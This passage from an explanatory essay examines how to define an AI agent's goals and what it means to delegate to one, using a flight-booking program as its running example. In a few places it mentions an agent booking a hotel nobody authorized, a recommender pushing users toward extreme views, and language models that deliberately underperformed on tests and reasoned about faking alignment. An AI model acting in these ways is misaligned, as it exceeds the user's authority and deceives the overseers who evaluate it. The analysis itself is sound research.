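The left side is the task in the agent's memory, and the right side is the task that the definition pairs with the agent. The agent's goal and its assigned task are therefore the same by definition. Goodwin adopts this condition to keep his definitions simple. He notes that an agent could learn by changing its models of the world and the task, and that a definition of learning agents would have to relax the condition.

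Dropping the equation would allow the task to change. A program that stores "Lisbon, Friday, under 300 euros" could replace it with "in Lisbon by 19:00" after finding the dinner in Ana's calendar. Dropping the equation would also allow a failure that the definitions currently exclude. Goodwin calls an agent sound if its models are accurate and it only replaces a plan with one that it predicts will succeed from at least the same starting states. He says a sound agent may still fail because its sensors or effectors are inadequate, or because it finds a good plan too late or not at all. Without the equation, it may also fail because it is competently pursuing a different task. If the assigned task is to get Ana to the dinner and the stored task is to earn 15 euros, the program can buy C without any fault in its models or planning.

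A stored task may also have no effect on behaviour. Goodwin's test of rationality compares a plan with the one that replaces it, so a program that never changes its plan passes. A booking program could therefore count as sound if it stored the right task and modelled the airlines perfectly but kept a plan that never buys anything. To call the stored task the program's goal, we would also need to know that it influences what the program does.

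### The goal as a useful description

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The observer is justified in doing so to the extent that the predictions are useful. The stance doesn't require anything in particular to be in a program's memory.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham used a light switch to test when it is useful to describe a machine as having a goal. We can describe the switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is coherent and predicts the switch's behavior perfectly, but it isn't useful because we understand the mechanism well enough to explain it more simply. The usefulness of attributing a goal therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows. For Ana, who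 can't read the booking program's code, "it sells whatever pays the company" may be the best prediction available. The engineer who wrote "sort by commission and buy the first" gains less from that description, because the rule is a simpler explanation of what the program does.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function. For each average level of utility that a policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and a degree of competence. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the program's actual choices and measure how much better it does than random guessing:

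MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here, π* is one of the model policies, d is the program's choice, s is what the program observes and n is the number of options. The sum is over the program's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the model policies.

The first example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

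The same calculation shows how little we can learn about the booking program from a single purchase. Suppose three flights fit the request in every search. One pays a commission, one is the most expensive and one arrives too late for the traveller, though the same flight can be more than one of these. The program always buys the flight that pays a commission. In Ana's search, flight C pays the commission, is the most expensive and arrives too late. Over many searches, the commission flight is the most expensive 60% of the time and the late one a third of the time.

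| Candidate goal | Score from Ana's search alone | Average score over many searches |
|---|---|---|
| earn the commission | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| sell the dearest seat | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| make the traveller late | 1.10 | 0 |
| satisfy the request as worded | 0 | 0 |

Choosing Flight C is equally good evidence that the program's goal is to earn commissions, to buy expensive tickets or to make Ana miss her dinner. More searches can distinguish between these goals. The last row is zero because every flight satisfies the request, so buying one of them is no evidence that the program was trying to satisfy it. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid world, where the score for the true goal fell as they made the goal easier to reach.

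The measure gives the same high score to a program that reliably defeats a goal as to one that reliably achieves it, so "get Ana to the dinner" also scores 1.10 on her search. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a negative sign. The choice of variables is a more serious problem. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any program that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They write that scoring a language model on the text it outputs therefore wouldn't be very insightful.

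A light switch also scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse, for the goal of passing current when we want it. MEG compares a goal with random guessing, while Shoham compares it with the best mechanical explanation. A high score means a goal predicts behaviour well, but an observer may still have a simpler way to predict it.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

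In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice now makes it slip three times out of four.

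A second kind of intervention separates ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. In general, Kenton and colleagues say that an agent values a result for its own sake if two conditions hold. The agent must still respond to changes in how the result comes about after the experimenter has cut off the result's further effects, and it must stop responding when its own actions no longer affect anything.

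MEG can't distinguish a goal that a program pursues for its own sake from one it pursues as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a program's choices affect a result only through an intermediate step, the program appears at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the result. A program that seeks commissions only to raise the company's profit will therefore score at least as high for seeking commissions as for seeking profit.

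To test the booking program, an experimenter could move the 15 euros from C to A. The test works only if the program can find out about the change. If it reads last month's list of commissions, it will keep buying C and appear not to be pursuing the commission. The proof that the method identifies every agent and goal correctly also assumes that agents choose the best policy under every intervention. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time doesn't meet this assumption. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes or no, while theirs gives degrees.

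The result can also depend on how much of the system the experimenter includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since a trained policy usually changes only with retraining. A language model that reads about new commissions before it acts might adapt without retraining, and so could pass the test by itself.

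Interventions can reveal a goal that the designers meant to exclude. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often fit such a model to records of past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the predictions, and then the system's policy. The system would still be adapting to how it influences people.

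### Three programs that buy flight C

The four accounts agree about some booking programs and disagree about others. The first program below looks up every flight's commission and buys the flight with the highest one. The second always buys from C's airline, which the company chose because it pays commissions. For the third, the company wanted satisfied travellers, but its engineers trained the program to maximize revenue because revenue was easier to measure.

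| Program | Built for | Stored in memory | Best prediction | Found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks up commissions | commissions | commissions | commissions | commissions |
| always buys from one airline | commissions | that airline | that airline or commissions, as long as only that airline pays | nothing for the program alone, commissions for the program and company together |
| trained on revenue | satisfied travellers | hard to read | commissions | commissions, at least if retraining is allowed |

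Suppose C's airline stops paying. The first program switches to another airline, while the second keeps buying from the old one until somebody at the company rewrites it. If Ana objects to being sold the wrong flight because an airline paid for it, her complaint about the second program is about the company. With the third program, the company can truthfully tell her that it set out to please travellers. That may affect how much she blames the company, but it doesn't affect which flight she gets next time.

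Intervention seems the best of the four for deciding whether to rely on a program, because Ana needs to know what the program will do when her interests and the company's diverge. But she is poorly placed to use it, because she can't change the commissions and usually sees only her own purchases. An auditor with access to the program could change the commissions and see other customers' purchases.

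### Tests on language models

Recent work has applied several of these ideas to language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal stated in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

The score is 1 if the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't complete the task perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest blocks it can find. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17.5 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.6.

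Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do on the full task if it fully used its abilities. They first tested parts of the task separately. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. They then put the errors from these tests into a simulation of the full task. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

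Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't make it fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

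A low score doesn't show what else a model might be pursuing. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and they note that training a model to finish quickly could conflict with careful measurement. The booking program that seeks commissions and a program that is merely careless would both score badly on getting Ana to her dinner.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a goal in a model's behaviour and internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal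 moves were towards the key. They suggest the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a purpose absent from its instructions was influencing its behaviour, though 97.2% of its moves were still optimal.

They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to decode the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually found the goal square, though it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. The model's moves were optimal for the decoded grid 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded grid, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to a given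 square.

This is partial evidence for a goal in the sense of something stored inside the program. But a model can have a map that shows the goal square without trying to get there, just as a booking program can have Ana's dinner in its calendar without trying to get her to it. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by editing its internal activity. Editing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. Editing all layers at once could change the moves, but only at certain points in the text. So it is still unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found.

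### Trying to do what the user wants

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This could mean that the AI is aiming at whatever the person wants (the *de dicto* reading) or at a particular thing that the person happens to want (the *de re* reading).

Suppose a program aims at whatever Ana wants. It finds an outdated calendar entry that puts the dinner on Saturday, concludes that she would like Friday evening at home before she leaves, and buys C. It is trying to do what she wants on the first reading but not on the second, because she doesn't want to leave late. Another program, run by a Lisbon hotel, tries to get every guest to the city by Friday afternoon, and it buys B. This program is trying to do what Ana wants only on the second reading, because she happens to want to arrive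 by then but her wishes play no part in its choice.

Christiano means the first reading. In his example, an AI buys apples for someone who actually prefers oranges, and he counts it as aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted. An aligned program can therefore buy flight C. This reading separates two problems with different remedies. Better information about Ana would correct the program with the old calendar entry, but it might only help a program that seeks commissions to sell her the wrong flight more effectively.

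We can distinguish the two readings by intervening. If Ana's dinner moves to Saturday and both programs learn of it, the first one reconsiders her flight, while the hotel's program still gets her there on Friday afternoon. A test that used only travellers with Friday dinners would miss the difference. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about agents that take instructions, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only when the candidate goal can depend on the instruction.

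The readings also differ in what the program stores. On the second reading, Goodwin's stored task would be a fixed set of histories, such as those in which Ana lands by 19:00, and the program would need a new task whenever her plans changed. On the first, the stored task could stay the same while the program's estimate of her wishes changed, as in an assistance game. But that task would have to refer to what Ana wants, and Goodwin's tasks can do that only if her wishes eventually affect something an observer could see, such as a complaint on Saturday morning.

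A program might also aim at whatever Ana wants only because satisfied customers come back and bring in more commissions. It would adapt to every change in her plans, so it would pass the test that the hotel's program fails. An experimenter could test for this motive by making future sales independent of her satisfaction and checking whether the program still took her wishes into account. It isn't obvious that Ana should mind if it didn't. A human travel agent who would stop work if the fees stopped can still be acting for the client, so requiring a program to pursue Ana's goal for its own sake is probably too strict.

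## How a goal passes from user to program

Two things must happen before a program can try to get Ana to her dinner because she wants to be there. Ana must delegate, which means relying on the program to do something for her, and the program must adopt her goal, which means taking it on because it is hers. Several formal theories describe these steps, but they differ on what the user hands over and how much of a mind the program needs to receive it.

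### The coffee cup

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, complained that Wooldridge and Jennings had left out the second sense of "agent", one who acts for another, and based their own theory on it. Like Goodwin, they wrote the theory in Z. It has three levels:

- An object has attributes, which are features that someone could perceive, and actions that it is capable of.
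- An agent is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can produce goals. Greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce.

The third level is needed because some agents have to generate their own goals. If every agent got its goals from another agent, no goal could ever arise.

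Under these definitions, an empty cup on a desk is only an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it is only an object again once nobody has a use for it. A rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. What counts as an agent can also depend on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea will leave it on the table if he thinks it is storing a customer's tea, and clear it away if he thinks it isn't.

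Luck and d'Inverno's definition of "agent" includes a cup, because the cup satisfies a goal even though it doesn't possess one. They never required an agent to be intelligent, and they accept that ordinary programs are agents too, since people design them to satisfy goals. Many readers will take the cup as a refutation, because a definition this broad doesn't seem to identify anything special about programs that book flights. In Luck and d'Inverno's view, software agents are new because the relationship between user and program has become explicit.

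The reply is consistent, and the cup doesn't refute a definition meant to cover everything that serves a purpose. But the reply leaves the theory with little means of specifying whose agent a program is. The theory defines an agent as something that acts for another, yet its schema for an agent lists attributes, actions and goals but not the person whose goals they are. My cup of coffee and my neighbour's could therefore have exactly the same description.

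The wording also shifts between something that satisfies a goal and something that has a goal associated with it. A cracked cup is associated with the goal of storing coffee but doesn't satisfy it. If agents have to satisfy their goals, a program that buys flight C was never Ana's agent for getting to the dinner. The second reading must be better, because under the first, a program that failed its user would not count as that user's agent.

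A second paper from the same year, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, describes how adoption works in three cases. An idle object takes on whatever goals a user gives it. If the object is already in use, a new user has to consider the current one. For example, if an office-mate is using the cup as a paperweight, the new user can ask her to release it, find a way to share it, or simply take it for coffee and risk a quarrel. An autonomous agent has to be persuaded, because it adopts a set of goals only if no other set it knows of would serve its motivations better.

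Like the cup on the papers, a booking program on a company's servers is already in use, because the company sells seats with it. In these schemas, an agent that adopts a new goal keeps any goals it already has. The program would therefore have two goals, to sell a seat that pays a commission and to find Ana a Friday flight under 300 euros, and flight C satisfies both. If the program has motivations of its own, it adopts her goal only when doing so serves those motivations. Her goal does not take priority over the others in either case.

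### An action together with its result

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi include the user from the start. A user, Ana, delegates when she needs or likes another agent's action and makes it part of her own plan. The other agent adopts her goal if it has that goal because she has it, and only for as long as she does. The last condition is useful for testing whether a program has adopted her goal. If Ana calls off her trip and tells the program, but it keeps looking for flights, it had some other reason for looking.

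In this theory, Ana delegates a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its result. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the pair a task, although a task in Goodwin's sense leaves out the means. They argue that anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and that anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even if she doesn't know which. For Ana, α is buying a ticket and g is having a ticket for Friday that cost less than 300 euros. The dinner belongs to the larger plan that contains the pair, not to α or g.

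In weak delegation, one party relies on something the other will do anyway. Suppose a colleague's program posts a list of cheap Lisbon fares every morning for the colleague's own use. Ana knows this and waits for Wednesday's list instead of searching for fares herself. The colleague needn't know about her plan, and the program needn't have any information about it. Strict delegation requires an agreement between the two parties. In the table, A delegates and B acts, and "no" means that the condition isn't required.

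| Condition | Weak delegation | Strict delegation |
|---|---|---|
| A has the goal that the task be achieved | yes | yes |
| A believes that B has the power to achieve it | yes | yes |
| A believes that B will achieve it in time | yes | yes |
| A prefers to achieve it through B | yes | yes |
| A has the goal of achieving it through B | yes | yes |
| A has the goal of not achieving it alone | yes | yes |
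| B intends to achieve it | A has to believe so, if B has a mind | yes, for A |
| B believes that it has the power to achieve it | no | yes |
| B believes that achieving it is a goal of A | no | yes |
| B is socially committed to A to achieve it | no | yes |
| A and B mutually believe all of this | no | yes |

Mutual belief means that both parties believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on.

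The conditions on A's beliefs look too strong. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) gives the example of a teacher who may reasonably delegate a task to students she doesn't believe competent to complete it. Ana might likewise send a request with little hope of a seat. It would be odd to say she hadn't delegated anything, so the second and third rows probably describe the usual case.

Strict delegation allows flight C. Ana wants a Friday ticket under 300 euros, the program commits to getting her one, both know this, and the program fulfils the commitment. The agreement binds the program to the pair (α, g), which doesn't include the dinner.

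### What the user leaves open

A delegation is closed if the user specifies the task completely, as in "Buy seat 14C on flight A with this card now," and open if the user specifies only part of it, often just the result, as in "Get me to Lisbon on Friday." Falcone and Castelfranchi allow every degree in between, and doubt that delegation to an autonomous agent can be completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. A user can also leave open whether and when to act. A user who says "Buy if the fare drops below 200 euros" gives the program the condition, but one who says "Buy when the price looks right" leaves the program to work it out.

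People leave details open partly to save effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on ignorance. Ana doesn't know which seats will be on sale when the program looks, so she can't specify one. When she delegates the trip openly, she also delegates the search for a plan and perhaps the choice between several. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand out work, makes nearly the same distinction between "atomic execution" of a narrow specification and "open-ended delegation", in which the agent may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals.

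Falcone and Castelfranchi define both kinds by what each party believes, so the user and the program can disagree about which kind applies. Ana may believe that she has left the program to find her a sensible flight, while the program treats her sentence as a complete specification and buys the first match. This can happen without either of them misreading a word, and it is perhaps the most natural explanation of how an honest program could buy flight C.

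Checking the result can also be delegated. Ana can check the ticket herself, ask a third party to do it, leave it to the program, or have nobody check it. If she leaves it to a program that has adopted only (α, g), the program will compare the ticket with g and approve flight C. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the program becomes more autonomous as Ana specifies the task less fully, gives up more of the checking, and leaves more decisions to the program.

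Tomašev and colleagues would allow delegation only where someone can verify the result precisely, and would keep dividing a task until every piece meets that standard. Ana's sentence already meets it, because anyone can read the date and price on a ticket. Tomašev and colleagues also define trust as the user's degree of belief that an agent can follow "explicit constraints and implicit intent". The verification rule protects Ana's explicit constraints better than her implicit intent, because nobody has written down that intent to check the result against.

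### Five levels of help

An agent can adopt more than the user delegated, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels.

| Level | What the agent adopts | On Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | exactly what the user delegated | buys a Friday flight under 300 euros, possibly C |
| Overhelp | more than the user delegated, without changing her plan | buys flight B and reserves a taxi from the airport to the restaurant |
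| Critical help | the result the user wanted, but with a different action or plan | learns that airport staff will strike on Friday, and buys a coach ticket to Lisbon for that day |
| Critical overhelp | more than the user delegated, with a different action or plan | buys the coach ticket and reserves a room near the coach station |
| Hyper-critical help | a goal or interest that the user didn't take into account, at the expense of the delegated task | finds a hospital appointment on Friday that Ana has forgotten, and books Saturday instead |

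The pair of action and result is most useful for critical help, because the agent keeps the result g and replaces the action α. But the classification depends on how one writes the pair. The coach ticket is critical help if g is "Ana is in Lisbon on Friday", but if g is "Ana has a plane ticket", the program hasn't produced the result.

A program that picks flight A because of the dinner presumably gives overhelp, since it adopts a goal Ana didn't delegate without changing her plan. The name seems odd, because a human assistant who checked the arrival time would think she had just done her job. Ana probably wants this much overhelp, but she may not want the taxi, which costs money and wasn't part of her request. Choosing one level of help for the whole errand therefore wouldn't be enough.

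Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these differences to cause no trouble, because the agent is acting to help and the user usually expects some initiative. They describe three ways it can still go wrong. The program may change one part of a plan without regard to the rest, for example by buying Ana a coach ticket when a friend is already going to meet her at the airport. Its prediction of what an action will achieve may differ from the user's, for example if Ana knows that the coach always arrives late. Or the program may overstep its role, even if its idea is good. In one of the errors in HINTBench, an agent asked to compare three hotels books one, which is overhelp that nobody had authorized.

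Some later designs separate identifying a helpful action from deciding whether to take it. *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) describes an assistant that anticipates a user's needs and acts on its own initiative. *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2009) gives such an assistant an additional layer that identifies actions that might help and determines when it is appropriate to perform them. On Ana's trip, the program could identify reserving the taxi as helpful but determine that it would not be appropriate to do so, in which case it might suggest the reservation and wait.

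All five levels assume that the agent is trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly leave aside any goals of the agent's own and the conflicts they could cause. A program that buys flight C for the commission still gives Ana literal help, and the scale has no level for an agent that fulfils a request in a way that suits someone else.

### Responsibility for another's actions

Norman and Reed reject the idea that a user always delegates an action and a result together. A user may care only that someone performs a particular act, or only that a state of affairs comes about. Their logic has an operator for each:

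- S_x A means that x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A;
- T_x α means that x is responsible for the execution of the action α.

"Buy a ticket for flight A" gives the program the second kind of responsibility, and "Have me in Lisbon by 19:00" gives it the first. If the airline cancels flight A an hour after the purchase, a program told to buy the ticket has finished its work, while one told to get Ana to Lisbon has to find another way. Buying a ticket also has a result, as Falcone and Castelfranchi could reply, because Ana then has a ticket. But she needs a different result when the airline cancels the flight, and the two operators make it easier to say which one she delegated.

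Neither operator requires x to act in person, so one can go inside the other. S_x T_y α means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for α, and two rules follow from it:

S_x T_y α → T_y α

S_x T_y α → T_x α

If x is Ana and y is the program, the first rule makes the program responsible for the purchase. The second rule makes Ana responsible too. It comes from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Delegation therefore leaves both the user and the program responsible.

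If α is "buy a Friday flight under 300 euros", these rules make Ana responsible for buying some such flight, but not for buying flight C in particular. The logic has no rule for getting from a general description of an act to a more specific one. That seems right, since the program chose among the three flights.

A harder question is what Ana is responsible for if the program might do something in the future. Norman and Reed consider a psychiatric consultant who releases a patient, who then goes home and murders his family. Write F A for "A is true at some point in a possible future". They compare two rules:

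S_x F S_y A → S_x F A

S_x F S_y A → F S_x A

Under the first rule, the consultant is responsible for making the murder possible, which might support a charge of negligence. Under the second, he may be responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed adopt the first rule and argue that legal systems generally don't accept the second. Similarly, if Ana lets a program keep her card details, she is responsible for making a bad purchase possible, but not for the purchase itself.

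The word "responsible" has an unusual meaning here. The logic also contains the rule S_x A → A, so a program can be responsible for getting Ana to Lisbon only if she gets there. In ordinary use, people usually ask who was responsible for a task when it has failed.

Another part of the theory covers duties. When x has suitable authority over y, a command from x creates a social commitment for y, who must satisfy the command "wholeheartedly", a notion Norman and Reed take from Charles Hamblin's book on imperatives. At every moment after the command, y must have at least a partial strategy for carrying it out and must act on that strategy. A result doesn't count if it came about by accident or would have come about anyway. This avoids one odd consequence of Goodwin's definitions, under which a payroll program succeeds at the task of making the sun rise.

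### Passing the task on

Wholehearted satisfaction doesn't require the program to do the work itself. It can carry out Ana's command by giving the same command to another program, which then acquires a commitment of its own. Suppose the booking program (y) gets a reseller's program (z) to buy the ticket, so that S_x S_y T_z α is true, with Ana as x. The rules then give:

S_x S_y T_z α → S_x T_z α → T_x α

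S_x S_y T_z α → S_y T_z α → T_y α

The statement S_y T_z α also implies T_z α, so Ana, the booking program and the reseller's program are all responsible for the purchase. A longer chain would work the same way.

An ordinary command allows this. A manager who asks the team's best writer for a report may not want someone else to write it, so Norman and Reed show how to add a guard to the command:

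T_y α ∧ ∀z ¬S_y T_z α

Under the second part, y is not responsible for anyone else's being responsible for α. Ana could use this to stop the booking program from leaving the purchase to a reseller. But the guard covers only the action α, so the program could still pass on the search for flights, and perhaps her calendar with it, unless she added a second guard for the search. A user can also require delegation, as when someone tells a builder to find a person who can plaster properly.

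Another problem is that several programs given the same request may each carry it out. Norman and Reed define a command to a group in which every member is responsible for seeing that at least n members do the task. With two programs and n = 1, each is responsible for the purchase whichever of them makes it, so each has to take account of what the other is doing. But the definition sets only a minimum, so it is also satisfied if both programs buy Ana a ticket. Norman and Reed recognize that some commands call for exactly one person to act, which would need a further condition.

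Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with who is liable when a chain of delegation fails. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A has a contract only with B. When C makes a mistake, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. B also has to check C's work and pass on signed evidence of it, and can't avoid liability by blaming C. This is compatible with the logic, under which Ana is also responsible for the purchase, because being responsible for an act doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

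Users could not be expected to check the tenth program in a chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. They also suggest that each agent pass on only the permissions the next one needs. For instance, the reseller's program might get permission to charge one fare to Ana's card but no access to her mail.

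Intentions can get lost along the chain even if permissions don't leak. Suppose the first program has read about the dinner but tells the second only "Lisbon, Friday, under 300 euros". The second can't recover what the first left out, so flight C again looks acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", a term from organization theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They write that a current AI system complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation of its safety training or instructions, so small misunderstandings can spread quickly through a chain. They propose that agents should recognize and question requests that are acceptable but too ambiguous. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents seldom asked about a missing constraint, which suggests that this will take some work.

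### Requests that cannot all be met

So far each user has made one request that the program could carry out. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) describes an assistant whose user can delegate tasks that are inconsistent, infeasible or both. The user can also give the assistant "advice", meaning guidance and preferences about how it executes and manages the tasks. The framework builds on the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires about how the world should be, and intentions it has committed to. In most versions of the model, desires may conflict but intentions should be consistent with each other.

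Suppose the program has bought Ana a nonrefundable ticket for flight A for 180 euros. Forgetting about Lisbon, she then asks it to get her to a meeting in Oslo on the same Friday evening. Each request is feasible alone, but the program can't fulfill both. In the schemas of Luck and d'Inverno, it could add Oslo to its goals anyway. Under Norman and Reed's rule, nobody can be responsible for achieving contradictory states of affairs. This correctly implies that the program can't succeed at both requests, but it doesn't help the program choose between them.

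Myers and Yorke-Smith propose a single mechanism for adopting goals and revising commitments. Ana's two trips show why combining them makes sense. The program has to compare different combinations of goals and commitments, because it would refuse the Oslo trip however important the meeting was if it treated existing commitments as fixed, and it would discard a ticket for even a trivial request if it always made room for the newest one.

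Say that being in Lisbon is worth 500 euros to Ana, being in Oslo is worth 600, and the fare to Oslo is 150.

| When the Oslo request arrives | Value of going to Lisbon | Value of going to Oslo | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the program buys flight A | 500 − 180 = 320 | 600 − 150 = 450 | Oslo |
| after it buys flight A | 500 | 600 − 150 = 450 | Lisbon |

The same two requests lead to different choices because the program can't get the 180 euros back after the purchase. If Ana's advice is that work always comes before social events, the program should book Oslo in both cases. Because so much is at stake either way, it should probably ask her first.

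An infeasible request is a simpler case. If Ana wants to fly for under 100 euros and no such fare exists, a program that commits to finding one may search until Friday. It would do better to tell her there is none and keep the request in case fares fall. In both examples, Ana has delegated a task that the program hasn't adopted, at least not yet. Strict delegation excludes this state, because its definition requires the agent to accept the task.

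### What the program needs to have in mind

The theories assume very different things about the two parties' minds.

| Theory | In the user | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno | a goal, and the motivations that produced it | nothing, unless it is autonomous, in which case motivations |
| Falcone and Castelfranchi, weak delegation | beliefs about the agent, a preference and goals | nothing |
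| Falcone and Castelfranchi, strict delegation | the same, and beliefs about what the agent believes | beliefs about itself and the user, an intention to act for her, and a commitment |
| Norman and Reed | an intention | a strategy and a commitment |
| Myers and Yorke-Smith | tasks and advice to communicate | beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Tomašev and colleagues | a degree of trust | enough understanding to notice when a request is ambiguous |

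Any program can receive a weak delegation, as can an object such as a cup. Programs built on the belief-desire-intention model store items that their designers call beliefs and intentions, but whether a stored goal deserves the name depends on whether it influences what the program does. Norman and Reed concede that mental states haven't featured strongly in their model. They define a strategy as assigning a deed to every possible history. This is almost exactly how Wooldridge defines an agent, so every program that acts can be said to have a strategy. A tester could observe whether the program keeps to a strategy for carrying out Ana's command.

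Strict delegation has the most demanding conditions. A language-model agent can state what Ana wants, plan for it and drop the plan when she cancels, which for many purposes is a good reason to say it intends to book her flight for her. Mutual belief is more doubtful. When Ana and the program make different assumptions about what she would mention, they agree about the ticket but don't share an understanding of what it is for. People also make agreements on mistaken assumptions, so this doesn't show that programs are incapable of strict delegation. It does suggest that all the conditions are met less often than the word "delegate" implies.

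Commitment is even harder to find in a program. It can write "I'll book it", but it normally loses nothing if it doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before they start and forfeit it if they fail and the user wins a dispute. The deposit gives somebody a reason to keep the promise, but a booking program's deposit would presumably come from the company. The company would then have the commitment, while the program would have the information about Ana's plans, so Ana's delegation would be strict only if one counted the two together.

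Tomašev and colleagues write that most present agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda" that they would pursue against their users' instructions. They add that, in controlled experiments, language models have deliberately underperformed on tests and reasoned about pretending to be aligned. The purchase of flight C doesn't require such behavior, because it doesn't go against Ana's instructions and it serves the company's agenda, not the agent's own. Tomašev and colleagues expect such problems to grow as more agents act for different people and organizations that don't know each other's objectives.

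## What "on behalf of" adds

A program may have fully adopted Ana's goal and still have no permission to spend her money, and the airline may have no reason to treat its order as hers. "On behalf of" therefore concerns more than what the program is trying to do. It also concerns whether Ana has authorized the program to act for her and whether those it deals with have reason to treat its actions as hers.

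### Four meanings of the phrase

When people say that someone did something on Ana's behalf, they may mean any of these:

- benefit: the act served her interests;
- place: the act was something she would otherwise have done herself;
- authority: she had given permission for the act;
- attribution: the act counts as hers, so that its consequences fall on her.

An assistant who books the right flight for Ana usually does all four at once, which is probably why "on behalf of" covers them all. But each can occur without the other three.

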